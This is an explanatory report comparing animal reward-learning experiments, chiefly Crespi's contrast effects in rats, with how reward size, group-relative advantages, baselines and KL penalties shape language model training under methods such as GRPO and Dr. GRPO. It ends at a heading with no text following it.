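# What animal learning experiments teach about reward design for language models

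## How rewards change behaviour in animals and in language models

Reward training changes behaviour by following the behaviour the trainer wants with a good outcome. Animal trainers usually use food. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use numerical scores. A program or a second model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Both kinds of trainer sometimes get behaviour they didn't intend to encourage.

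Psychologists saw rewards produce unexpected behaviour in animals decades before anyone trained a language model. They found that how fast a rat runs towards food depends partly on the rewards it previously got there, and that animals keep trying longer after rewards stop if those rewards came irregularly. Pigeons fed on a timer developed routines that had no effect on when the food came. Raccoons and pigs that had learned a trick for food reverted to instinctive habits and lost the food as a result. How much these findings can guide reward design for AI depends on how similar the underlying mechanisms of animal and AI training are.

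### Learning from reward in animals

The basic principle comes from the American psychologist Thorndike's experiments with hungry cats, reported in *Animal Intelligence* (1911). He shut each cat in a small barred box with food in sight outside. The cat could open the door with a simple act, such as catching a wire loop, turning a wooden button or pressing a lever, depending on the box. Thorndike timed each escape and repeated the trial until the time was short and nearly constant. If a cat failed to escape, he took it out and did not feed it.

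Thorndike summed up such results in the *law of effect*. When satisfaction closely follows a response, the response becomes more firmly connected with the situation and is more likely to recur there, while discomfort weakens the connection. He added that greater satisfaction strengthens the connection more, a claim that later work on rats complicated.

Thorndike defined "satisfaction" by the animal's behaviour: a satisfying state is one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep. The modern term *reinforcement* removes the suggestion of feelings. It means that an outcome following a behaviour makes that behaviour more frequent.

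Two of Thorndike's qualifications matter later in this report. The first is that delaying a reward makes learning harder. He considered four boxes in which turning a button opens the door after one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds, and expected a cat to learn the first box fastest and almost certainly never to learn the last. The second is that some responses connect with a situation more readily than others. He found this hard to illustrate, but he was sure that an animal brings inherited and acquired tendencies to any new problem. These tendencies are the animal's *prior*, a term used here for whatever an animal or a model brings to training.

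Psychologists now call what the cats did *operant conditioning*, because the animal's own action produces the outcome. In *Pavlovian conditioning*, the outcome follows a signal whatever the animal does. *Conditioned Reflexes* (Pavlov, 1927) describes a dog that had often heard a metronome before meals. When the metronome sounded without food, the dog began to salivate after 9 seconds and produced eleven drops in 45 seconds. It also turned towards the place where food usually appeared and licked its lips. Even the sight of food is a learned signal. Puppies that had lived only on milk did not salivate at bread or meat until they had eaten them several times.

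*Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* recounts how B. F. Skinner, who made the study of operant behaviour a science of its own, distinguished behaviour that a stimulus elicits from behaviour that an animal emits with no obvious trigger. The procedures used to study the two can differ very little. In *Anticipation of Appetitive Operant Action Induces Sustained Dopamine Release*, researchers trained two groups of rats in the same kind of box with the same five-second light. One group got a food pellet as soon as the light went off. For the other group, a lever slid out when the light went off, and the rat got a pellet only if it pressed the lever within five seconds.

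Those two groups differ in *contingency*, the degree to which a reward depends on what the animal does. A common measure is the chance of reward after the action minus the chance of reward without it. If food follows 80% of actions and never comes otherwise, the contingency is 0.8. If food is just as likely without the action, the contingency is zero, even though food still follows 80% of actions.

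In *Personality and predisposition to form habit behaviours during instrumental conditioning in horses*, each horse first learned to touch two objects with its nose, each for a different food. The experimenters then gave the food for one object whether or not the horse touched it. Finally, they presented both objects without giving any food. A horse that is sensitive to contingency should then mostly touch the object whose food had always required a touch.

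That last step is also an example of *extinction*, the decline of a learned behaviour after its reward stops. Pavlov demonstrated extinction to a lecture audience with the same metronome dog. He sounded the metronome for 30 seconds at a time, two minutes apart, and gave no food. The dog's saliva fell to 3 drops, though a small disturbance in the audience briefly raised it from 5 to 7. Twenty-three minutes after the last trial, with no retraining, he sounded the metronome again and the dog produced 6 drops.

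That recovery means the dog had not simply lost the connection. Later research supports this. *The amygdala*, a review of work on a brain region involved in emotional learning, describes extinction as the formation of a new memory that inhibits the old one in a particular context. The old behaviour can return when the animal is moved to a different context. *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* reports this effect in humans and rodents as well as pigeons.

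### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating.

Most of a language model's training is *pretraining*. The model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Rothschild (2026) points out in *The New Associationism* that no person has to label anything, since the text already contains the correct answers. Pretraining gives the model most of its prior.

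A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. Developers therefore apply *supervised fine-tuning*, in which they collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers, using the same kind of small adjustments as in pretraining. In the next stage, training by reward, the model writes its own answers and receives scores for them, without being shown a right answer.

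In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network, the reward model, scores the language model's answers. People choose between two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the standard training loss as −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r is an answer's score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal and about 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 points. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, adding 100 to every score leaves it unchanged. A preference score therefore has no natural zero, unlike a rat's food reward, where zero means no food.

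For mathematics and programming, developers often use a *verifier* in place of a reward model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, groups verifiers by what they do. Some compare the final answer with a reference answer, some run the response (a program against its tests, for example), and some are language models acting as judges. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Verifiers make mistakes, and when one passes a wrong response, training rewards that response.

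### What the score does to the model

It helps here to treat the model as a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible response a probability. During training the policy produces *rollouts*, which are simply sampled responses, and each one receives a reward. The simplest way to learn from them is the policy gradient. For a response y to a prompt x:

change in weights = α × A × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives the response, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of weight change that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. The small positive number α sets the step size. A is the *advantage*, which is how much better the response scored than some baseline. On its own, a small step changes the log-probability of the sampled response in proportion to A. If an advantage of 1 raises the log-probability by 0.1, the response becomes about 10% more probable,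 and an advantage of −1 makes it about 10% less probable. *ExTra* (2026), a paper on exploration in this kind of training, uses the psychologists' verb "reinforce" for what the update does to a response with a positive advantage.

The baseline can be as simple as the average reward in the batch. Lambert explains that subtracting it makes the updates much less noisy without changing the expected update. The name of an early version of the rule, REINFORCE, includes a term from animal experiments. It stands for a phrase in which "offset reinforcement" means the reward minus its baseline.

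Much current work uses *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which takes its baseline from the model's other attempts at the same prompt. The algorithm samples a group of responses, scores them, and computes for each response i:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the deviations from it are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. The squared deviations average 0.25, so the standard deviation is 0.5. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) uses this definition, which averages the squares over the whole group. Software that instead divides the sum of squares by one less than the group size would give advantages of about ±0.87.

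So the update lowers the probability of the two failed responses instead of just leaving them unrewarded. If all four responses score the same, whether all 1 or all 0, every deviation is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that prompt.

GRPO also doesn't share the cats' trouble with delayed rewards. It typically gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a false start in a correct answer gets as much credit as the step that corrected it. Over many rollouts, the credit for irrelevant parts should tend to cancel out, because they appear in failures too. But if a feature appears more often in successes, its credit will not cancel out, even if it did nothing to cause them.

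Many training runs add a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The penalty grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy made before reward training. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that this keeps the model close to the language it learned in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Lambert notes that many recipes for reasoning models leave the penalty out.

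### Three things called "reward"

A good deal of confusion about animals and models comes from using one word for three things.

When a rat is rewarded with a food pellet, it smells the pellet, eats it and is slightly less hungry afterwards. This experience may also change what the rat does next time, possibly in part through something like a numerical learning signal that accompanies the meal. Rothschild cites research in which dopamine activity in the mammalian brain tracks the gap between expected and actual reward, much as a well-known family of learning algorithms does.

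In language model training, a reward is a number that scales a weight update. The scorer usually produces it after the model has finished writing, and in the standard set-up the number never appears in the text the model reads. Finding one pellet where it used to find ten is a disappointing event for a rat, but a model encounters no such event when its reward drops from 1 to 0.1. The drop may or may not change the size of the weight update, depending on how the algorithm rescales rewards. Whether a model can still come to anticipate its reward is an empirical question.

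The third sense is an incentive mentioned in a prompt, such as a user's promise of a $200 tip for a good answer. The promise is only text, so it can change the response but not the weights, and any effect depends on what the model learned in training. Rothschild stresses a related distinction between the slow adjustment of weights in training and the fast processing of a prompt in use. An experiment that offers a chatbot a tip tests how it processes a prompt, so it cannot show how reward training works.

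### When a resemblance is a parallel

Rothschild pairs operant conditioning with reinforcement learning, and Pavlovian conditioning with the prediction task of pretraining. These pairings hold at a fairly abstract level, as he intends. Because a brain and a training algorithm should not be expected to match part for part, "same mechanism" here means only that the same causal steps lead from the reward to the changed behaviour. Under this definition, a comparison between an animal finding and a model finding can have three outcomes.

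Rewards may change behaviour through the same mechanism in animals and in language models. The law of effect concerns "several responses made to the same situation", and its core arguably applies almost literally to GRPO, which samples several responses to the same prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. In both cases, reward can only select among things the learner already does at least occasionally. Where the mechanism is shared, an animal result is a reason to expect something similar in models, even in cases nobody has tested yet.

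Animals and language models may change their behaviour in similar ways through different mechanisms. Suppose a verifier stops rewarding one style of answer but continues to reward others. The unrewarded style will become rarer, which looks like extinction, but this happens because its answers score below the group mean and the update makes them less likely. Pavlov's dog salivated less even though no alternative response was earning more reward. Such a resemblance can help a designer anticipate a symptom, but it gives much less reason to expect an animal trainer's remedy to work.

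In other cases, animals and language models may have no parallel. If the verifier gives every response a reward of 0, all the advantages are zero, so the reward term doesn't change the model's behaviour, however long training continues. A model whose weights stay fixed also won't recover an old habit after a pause of twenty-three minutes.

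## Crespi's rats: what happens when a reward suddenly grows or shrinks

Thorndike thought that a greater satisfaction would strengthen a response more. If so, a rat should run down an alley faster for a lot of food than for a little, and it usually does. But its speed also depends on how much food it found there before, as the American psychologist Leo Crespi showed in *Quantitative Variation in Incentive and Performance in the White Rat* (1942).

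Crespi's hungry rats ran down a 20-foot alley to food. Each rat found 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 pieces, each weighing a fiftieth of a gram. Over about 20 trials, the rats with larger rewards came to run faster. Crespi then switched rats that had been getting other amounts to 16 pieces. Those used to 256 pieces slowed within a few trials and ended up slower than rats that had only found 16. Those used to one piece sped up and overtook the 16-piece rats. Crespi called the undershoot a "depression effect" and the overshoot an "elation effect".

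Psychologists now call these negative and positive contrast. Both are forms of *successive contrast*, in which a change in reward makes behaviour overshoot or undershoot that of subjects that always had the new reward. The comparison matters because a rat that slows down when its reward shrinks may just be adjusting to the new amount. It shows contrast only if it runs slower than a rat that always had the smaller reward.

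Researchers had seen animals react badly to a worse reward before Crespi did. In *The Effect of Change of Reward on the Maze Performance of Rats*, Elliott (1928) switched rats from bran mash to sunflower seeds, after which they made more errors than rats that had always run for seeds. In the same year, Tinklepaugh let rhesus monkeys watch him hide a piece of banana under one of two cups, then secretly replaced it with lettuce. Monkeys would normally accept lettuce, but Papini (2014) recounts in *Diversity of Adjustments to Reward Downshifts in Vertebrates* that a monkey that expected banana often refused the lettuce and turned aggressive towards the experimenter.

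### Learning and performance

The leading learning theory of the time could not easily explain how quickly Crespi's rats adjusted. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), Clark Hull assumed that the size of a reward limits how strong a habit can become. On this account, a habit takes many trials to build and should take many to weaken, so a rat moved from a large reward to a small one should slow down gradually. Crespi's rats slowed down much faster than that, even though they still knew how to run down the alley.

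Hull's theory had combined habit strength with the effect of reward size, but he later separated them. In *A Behavior System* (1952), habit strength depends on the number of rewarded trials, while the size of the reward sets *incentive motivation*, which multiplies the habit. Suppose a well-trained rat has a habit strength of 0.8, and that incentive is 1.0 for a large reward and 0.5 for a small one (these values are invented). When the reward shrinks, the rat's habit strength stays the same, but its tendency to run falls from 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

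This is the distinction between *learning*, what an animal has acquired, and *performance*, what it does on a given occasion. Two animals can perform equally even if their learning differs. Rats moved from a large reward to a small one soon run at the same speed as rats that have never had a large one, so timing them only at that stage would not reveal any lasting effect of the earlier rewards. But in *Reward magnitude shifts*, a report on rats in a runway, rats that had previously earned large rewards sped up faster than others when the large reward returned.

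Hull's revision explains why the change is fast, but not why the undershoot happens. A rat whose reward shrinks has a tendency of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the same as an equally well-trained rat that has always had the small reward, so the two should run at the same speed. Some other factor must make the first rat slower.

Larger rewards don't always make rats run faster. Wheeler (1974), in *Effects of Amount of Postshift Training on Resistance to Extinction*, trained 64 rats with 4, 8 or 11 pellets and planned to study what happened after the reward was reduced. But before any reduction took place, the rats given smaller rewards ran better, which ruined the planned analysis.

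### The argument over elation

Kenneth Spence, Hull's close collaborator, confirmed the depression effect but doubted the elation effect. Crespi had stopped running his comparison rats when he changed the others' rewards, so he estimated how fast they would have run by extending their earlier results. According to Wheeler, neither Crespi nor Zeaman, who reported a similar effect in 1949, had trained the rats long enough for their speed to level off. If the comparison rats were still improving, Crespi's estimate of their speed was too low. The "elated" rats might have been faster simply because they had had more practice.

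The objection does not weaken the evidence for the depression effect. If the comparison rats would have run even faster with more practice, Crespi's method underestimated how far the rats whose reward shrank had fallen behind.

Di Lollo and Lumsden (1962), in *The Crespi Effect*, repeated the experiment with five groups of six rats on a 10-foot runway. This time, they kept the comparison rats running after the reward changed. Rabin (1975), in *Effects of varying sucrose reinforcers and amobarbital sodium on positive contrast*, cites their study among the evidence that elation is harder to reproduce than depression.

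One possible reason is that rats on a large reward may already run about as fast as they can, so rats switched up to that reward can't outrun them. Mellgren (1972), in *Positive and Negative Contrast Effects Using Delayed Reinforcements*, avoided this ceiling by making every rat wait 20 seconds for its food at the end of the runway, which kept the rats from running at top speed. Half of them got 2 pellets and half got 22, and Mellgren then switched some rats in each group to the other amount. Both effects appeared. The rats moved up to 22 pellets ran faster than those that had always had 22, and the rats moved down to 2 ran slower than those that had always had 2.

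Rabin found positive contrast without a delay. Her rats ran down a 7-foot runway for sugar water, and the reward varied in strength (5% or 20% sugar) and amount (20 or 200 licks). After 60 trials, all of them got 200 licks of the 20% solution. Each undrugged group that had moved up from a poorer reward ran faster than the rats that had received the best reward throughout. Increasing only the amount produced the largest effect. Some researchers had suggested that rats on poor rewards lose weight and run faster because they are hungrier, but Rabin weighed her rats and found no statistically significant difference in weight.

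In his 1982 review of the field, Charles Flaherty wrote that positive contrast by then had enough support to be called reliable, contrary to two reviews from 1968. A constant delay before the reward helps produce it, and so does a long runway, which may partly explain why Crespi saw it in a 20-foot alley. Negative contrast is still the more reliable effect. One report on drug effects, *The effect of chlorpromazine on the depression effect*, calls it one of the most reliable phenomena in rat psychology.

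One reward can affect an animal's response to another even when neither reward changes over time. In *A Contrast Effect in Differential Conditioning*, Bower (1961) had the same rats run in two distinguishable alleys, one with 8 pellets at the end and the other with 1. They ran more slowly for the single pellet than rats that found a single pellet in both alleys, an effect called *simultaneous contrast*.

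### When the effect weakens or disappears

Negative contrast usually wears off. Wheeler reports that the rats return to the speed of the comparison group after enough trials with the small reward. Recovery takes longer after a bigger cut or longer training on the large reward.

Reducing the reward gradually can prevent the effect. When Gonzalez, Gleitman and Bitterman cut rats' reward from large to small in a series of little steps, running speed declined gradually and never undershot. But the steps have to be little. In another experiment that Wheeler describes, Shelton cut the reward from large to medium and then from medium to small, and each cut produced its own undershoot.

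Negative contrast also depends on hunger and past rewards. Hungry rats showed it in experiments where less hungry rats did not. Irregular rewards before the cut delayed or removed the effect. Capaldi and Lynch found that when rats had already experienced the small reward in the same runway, a second drop to it no longer produced negative contrast.

Whether a rat shows contrast may depend on what the experimenter measures. Sastre, Lin and Reilly (2005), in *Failure to Obtain Instrumental Successive Negative Contrast*, looked for it in both lever pressing and licking. In their first experiment, five lever presses earned a rat 30 seconds at a drinking spout. After six sessions with strong sugar water, the spout gave a weak saccharin solution instead. The rats made over 1,000 fewer licks in the first session after the change, and for four sessions they licked less than rats that had always had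 saccharin. Their rate of lever pressing also fell, but only to the other rats' level.

Three more experiments had the same outcome. The researchers replaced the lever with an empty spout that the rats had to lick, then used weak sugar water in place of saccharin, and finally moved the test to a runway. Each time, the rats drank less than the comparison group but did not work less for the drink. Sastre and colleagues suspect that the rats did other things that interfered with the measurement, so they treat the result as a failure of performance. Papini calls the missing effect with sugar solutions one of the most puzzling results in the field, and suggests that rats may find it hard to anticipate exactly how sweet a drink will be.

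### Why a smaller reward can do more than slow the rat down

The best-known explanation is frustration. Spence and Abram Amsel developed a version of it, which Bower extended to rewards that shrink without vanishing. In this account, a rat learns during training to expect the large reward as it runs. Finding less causes an unpleasant reaction, which the rat comes to associate with the alley through Pavlovian conditioning. On later trials, it begins to feel frustrated before it reaches the food, and this anticipated frustration makes it do things that conflict with running, such as stopping or turning away. The rat's expectation gradually adjusts to the small reward. Once that reward no longer disappoints, the frustration fades and the rat speeds up again. Amsel also used frustration to explain why behaviour persists after irregular rewards.

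E. J. Capaldi explained the effect without assuming that the rats were disappointed. On his account, each amount of reward acts as a distinct stimulus, and the rat has learned to run in the presence of the traces left by a large reward. After the cut, those traces are different, so the habit carries over only in part, much as a response trained to one musical tone is weaker to another. Psychologists call this loss a *generalization decrement*.

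The invented numbers from before show how this produces an undershoot. Suppose 60% of the habit carries over. The shifted rat's habit is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and its tendency is 0.48 times the small reward's incentive of 0.5, or 0.24. A rat that has always had the small reward keeps its full habit of 0.8, so its tendency is 0.4. The shifted rat catches up as it learns to run for the small reward.

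Both theories can explain why a gradual reduction does no harm. An expectation can fall in small steps along with the reward, and a habit carries over well between similar rewards. Capaldi's theory easily explains why a second drop had no effect in his runway, since the rats had already learned to run for the small reward. But when researchers measure drinking, repeated drops keep producing contrast in rats. Papini and colleagues found that contrast grew over four drops in two species of South American opossum.

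Positive contrast is the bigger problem for the generalization account, because an increase in reward is also a change. With the same numbers, a rat moved from the small reward to the large one has a tendency of 0.48 × 1.0 = 0.48, against 0.8 for a rat that has had the large reward all along. The shifted rat should therefore run slower, but in Mellgren's and Rabin's experiments the shifted rats ran faster.

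Rabin also gave some rats amobarbital, a sedative that dampens emotional reactions, and then raised their reward. The elation effect vanished, and these rats ran significantly slower than drugged rats that had always had the large reward. They had evidently noticed the improvement, because they drank faster on the first trial after it. Rabin concluded that positive contrast is an emotional response to a better reward. Her result also suggests that both accounts could be partly right, because a generalization decrement predicts the slower running that remained once the emotion was suppressed.

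Frustration may also help explain elation. Rabin notes that Crespi's elated rats were returning to a large reward after a period on a small one, and that in nearly all successful demonstrations before hers, the rats had already experienced the large reward. Those rats could have run faster out of relief at getting it back. Rabin's own rats had never had the large reward before the increase, so relief from a remembered loss cannot explain their speed.

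A third view is that an animal that finds less food than usual searches for the missing food. Papini describes an experiment in which starlings had learned to find mealworms in one of three cups. When all three cups held turkey crumbs instead, these birds ate less than birds that had always had crumbs, and they switched between cups more often. Searching makes sense when food has run out in one place but may be plentiful nearby. A straight alley offers nowhere else to look, so the search would show up there only as slow running.

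The searching and frustration explanations are compatible, and Papini suggests that frustration may drive an animal to start searching. Either could also explain why a worse reward sometimes makes animals do more. Babies about three months old learned to move a mobile by kicking, and when the experimenters reduced the mobile from ten pieces to two, the babies cried and kicked harder, a response that "depression" describes poorly.

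### Evidence from drugs, hormones and the brain

Papini's review gathers a good deal of evidence that emotion contributes to negative contrast in rats. Benzodiazepines, a family of anti-anxiety drugs, reduce the effect on drinking, and one of them also does so when infused directly into the amygdala. Rats release stress hormones after a drop in reward. Rats given one of these hormones, corticosterone, immediately after the first drop showed stronger contrast later, as if the hormone had strengthened their memory of the bad experience. Rats also become more sensitive to pain just after a drop.

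In the chlorpromazine study, rats showed the depression effect whether or not they received the drug, an antipsychotic. This means that not every calming drug prevents the effect. Still, the benzodiazepine and hormone results are hard to explain unless emotion plays some part in it.

The brain evidence also shows that "contrast" covers more than one mechanism, even in a single species. Damage to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, eliminated contrast in the part of the runway nearest the food but not in drinking. Damage to the part of the thalamus that handles taste eliminated contrast in drinking but not in the runway. In anticipatory contrast, a rat drinks less of a weak solution because it has learned that a stronger one will soon follow. The drugs that reduce ordinary contrast in drinking have no known effect on this form. Papini concludes that similar behaviour does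 not establish a similar mechanism, whether in two species or in two tasks given to one animal.

### Animals that adjust without undershooting

Negative contrast, or something close to it, occurs in many mammals, including mice, dogs, monkeys and human babies. Dogs switched from dried liver to ordinary dog pellets rejected the pellets more often than dogs that had always had pellets, and they moved away from the experimenter.

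Evidence for contrast outside mammals is patchy. Papini trained pigeons to peck a key for either 1 or 15 food pellets. The birds that got 15 learned faster, so the amount affected them. When he cut their reward to one pellet, they pecked less, but never less than birds that had always had one. Toads that ran to water behaved similarly, whether the experimenters varied the amount of water or the time the toads could spend in it. Goldfish adjusted gradually or not at all. The starlings did show contrast, but that experiment measured eating, while the pigeon experiments measured work. Rats can show contrast in one and not the other, so the difference between starlings and pigeons may come from the test rather than the species.

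Other comparisons suggest that pigeons and rats respond differently to a reduced reward. After a cut, a rat's behaviour depends on the ratio between the new reward and the one it expected, while a pigeon's pecking depends on the absolute size of the old reward. The pigeons, toads and goldfish all learned from rewards, and many of them responded differently to large and small ones, but they did not undershoot. Learning from reward therefore does not produce contrast by itself.

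## What the size of a reward does in language model training

Much of Crespi's experiment can be worked through for a language model with pencil and paper, because the rule that turns rewards into weight changes is a short formula. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 10 and a wrong answer 0, and the developer then cuts the reward for a right answer to 1. If there were a contrast effect, the model would do worse for a while than a model whose right answers had always earned 1.

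### Multiplying every reward by ten

Under GRPO the cut makes no difference at all. If four responses score 10, 0, 0 and 10, the mean is 5 and so is the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1 give the same four numbers. Multiplying the rewards by ten multiplies the deviations and the standard deviation by ten, and the two factors cancel. Adding 100 to every reward changes nothing either, because the mean also rises by 100. (Software usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation is very slightly inexact.)

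Rats usually run faster for more food, but increasing the size of the reward has no comparable effect in GRPO. A larger reward also doesn't help with a problem the model never solves, because the model learns nothing from a group of responses with identical scores. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, used one model's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems to estimate how often scores are identical. With eight responses per problem, about 44% of groups would be all right or all wrong.

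GRPO does preserve the spacing of rewards within a group. If three responses score 0, 1 and 10, the middle one gets an advantage of −0.59, but if they score 0, 9 and 10, it gets +0.59. With only two responses even the spacing disappears, and as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, all that remains is which of them scored higher. (Payoffs that a prompt merely mentions are a separate matter, though in *I-CALM* (2026) multiplying those by 10, 100 or 1,000 also had little effect on a model's answers.)

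In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1 then give advantages of ±0.5, and scores of 10, 0, 0 and 10 give ±5. Multiplying the rewards by ten makes the gradient ten times larger, as if the developer had raised the learning rate tenfold.

Whether the weights move ten times as far depends on the optimizer, the part of the software that applies the gradient. Adam, a common optimizer, divides each step by a running measure of the size of recent gradients, so it cancels the factor if rewards are ten times larger from the start. It doesn't fully cancel a change partway through training right away, because the running measure takes time to adjust. With Adam's default settings, and in the simplest case where every gradient points the same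 way, a tenfold cut shrinks the steps to about 11% of their normal size within 50 updates, and they are still only about 16% after 1,000. A tenfold increase makes the steps about five times too large within 20 updates.

These lags depend on earlier rewards and go in the same directions as Crespi's depression and elation effects. But they change how fast the model learns, while Crespi measured his rats' behavior. A model that answers well before the reward is cut still answers well afterward, but improves more slowly for a while.

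Reward size can also affect the final policy if the developer uses a KL penalty and doesn't normalize the rewards. When training maximizes the reward minus β times the penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the frozen copy times exp(reward/β). Suppose the frozen copy gives a right and a wrong answer equal chances, and β is 1. A reward of 1 for the right answer raises its probability to about 73%, and a reward of 10 raises it to about 99.995%. If the developer then cut the reward from 10 to 1, the probability would drift down to about 73%, the same level as if the reward had always been 1. Papini's pigeons also adjusted to a smaller reward without showing contrast.

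### A success among failures

In GRPO, the same reward can produce a larger or smaller advantage depending on the other rewards in the group. If one of eight responses scores 1 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful response gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.33, or about 2.65. If seven of the eight score 1, each successful response gets an advantage of only 0.125 / 0.33, or about 0.38.

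| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Relative size of whole update, GRPO | Relative size of whole update, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

GRPO's comparison of rewards within a prompt resembles simultaneous contrast. Bower's rats ran more slowly for one pellet if another alley held eight, and a reward of 1 in GRPO gives a smaller advantage beside other rewards of 1 than beside zeros. However, Bower's two alleys were two situations, and the closest equivalent in training is two prompts, whose rewards GRPO doesn't compare. If right answers earn 8 on one prompt and 1 on another, and wrong answers earn 0 on both, the advantages are the same on both prompts if the number of right answers is the same.

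The two effects look alike, but they also differ in where the comparison happens. Bower's rats had to remember one alley while running in the other. The language model isn't told how its other responses scored, because the training software does the subtraction and then discards the group. Contrast changes how a rat behaves towards a reward it has already learned about, whereas the group comparison only sets how strongly the model learns from each response.

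### Whether to divide by the standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues objected to GRPO's division by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. When they derived the update from the goal of maximizing expected reward, the standard deviation did not appear in it. They also removed GRPO's division by response length, which makes the penalty per token smaller for longer wrong answers. In their experiments, the two changes together made wrong answers considerably shorter.

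Bay and Yearick proved that, with rewards of 1 and 0, the update from a prompt equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between the average direction favouring right responses and the average direction favouring wrong ones. For a given difference, an evenly split group therefore has the largest effect under both methods, as the table shows. The division narrows the gap between even and uneven groups, so a group with one success moves the model 66% as far as an even split under GRPO, compared with 44% under Dr. GRPO. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, the division makes the formula respond most to almost-decided prompts and hardly at all to contested ones, but this is true only of the largest single advantages, not of the whole update.

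The extra weight isn't necessarily a defect. In Bay and Yearick's analysis, for very large groups, a small improvement on a prompt with a 5% success rate counts about 2.3 times as much as the same improvement at 50%. They also simulated training on 6,000 prompts, using a single adjustable number in place of the model for each prompt. The hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average success rate of 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. A real language model shares its parameters across prompts, so the simulation shows only the effect of the formula.

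Neither method removes a subtler bias in the group mean. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts affects training only when at least one succeeds, so the mean of such a group is at least 0.125 rather than 0.05. This makes the success look less exceptional than it is. On an easy problem the bias is reversed. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation rescales the bias without eliminating it.

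### A baseline that lags behind

GRPO computes a new baseline for every group, so the baseline falls as soon as the reward does. Some other algorithms use a baseline that depends on earlier training, either a running average of past rewards or the output of a second network that learns to predict rewards. Such a baseline is too high just after the reward is reduced.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, and gets a reward of 10 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 8, and the baseline has settled there. The reward for a right answer then drops to 1. A right answer now has an advantage of 1 − 8 = −7 and a wrong one has 0 − 8 = −8, so the update makes whatever the model samples less likely, even a right answer. If the baseline moves a tenth of the way towards the current average at each update, and the success rate stays at 80%, right answers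 keep getting negative advantages for about 35 updates.

On the surface this is very close to Amsel's account of frustration, with the baseline in place of the rat's expectation. Yet the model's success rate has no systematic tendency to fall. Probabilities must sum to 1, so making a wrong answer less likely makes the right one more likely. Imagine that one weight sets the odds of a right answer. At a success rate of 80%, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.2 for a right answer and −0.8 for a wrong one. Averaging over both answers gives the expected change:

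with the old baseline of 8: 0.8 × (−7) × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−8) × (−0.8) = 0.16

with the correct baseline of 0.8: 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) × (−0.8) = 0.16

Both baselines push the model towards the right answer equally hard on average. Liu, Chen and colleagues prove in an appendix that, in general, subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected update as long as the baseline doesn't depend on which response the model sampled. This is because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own responses. Amsel's frustration, by contrast, specifically discourages running.

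The old baseline does make training noisier. In this example, a single response pushes the weight 1.4 in the wrong direction 80% of the time and 6.4 in the right direction the other 20%. The standard deviation of the push is about 13 times as large as with the correct baseline. Adam also takes smaller steps when gradients are noisy, which slows learning further.

Noise of this kind can harm training. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs*, trained small models on a single mathematics problem, sampling one response per round and subtracting no baseline. With rewards of 1 and 0, a Llama model went from solving the problem about 10% of the time to solving it every time in around 200 rounds. With rewards of 0 and −1, the Llama and Qwen models failed to learn it. The gap between right and wrong was the same in both cases, and the second scheme is equivalent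 to the first with a baseline stuck at 1. The models probably failed because right answers didn't change the model, while each wrong answer only pushed it away from one of many possible wrong answers. This is a harsher case than a one-off cut in reward, after which a lagging baseline eventually catches up. Still, an individual run could get worse after a cut even though the expected update points the right way.

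The proof also assumes that the current version of the model wrote the responses. Developers often train on responses from a slightly older version. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both explain that the baseline then affects more than noise. Without a correction for the age of the responses, a baseline that is too high pushes the model away from what the older version tended to write. If the model has recently been getting better at a question, that push favours right answers even more, which is the opposite of Crespi's depression effect.

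### Several rewards at once

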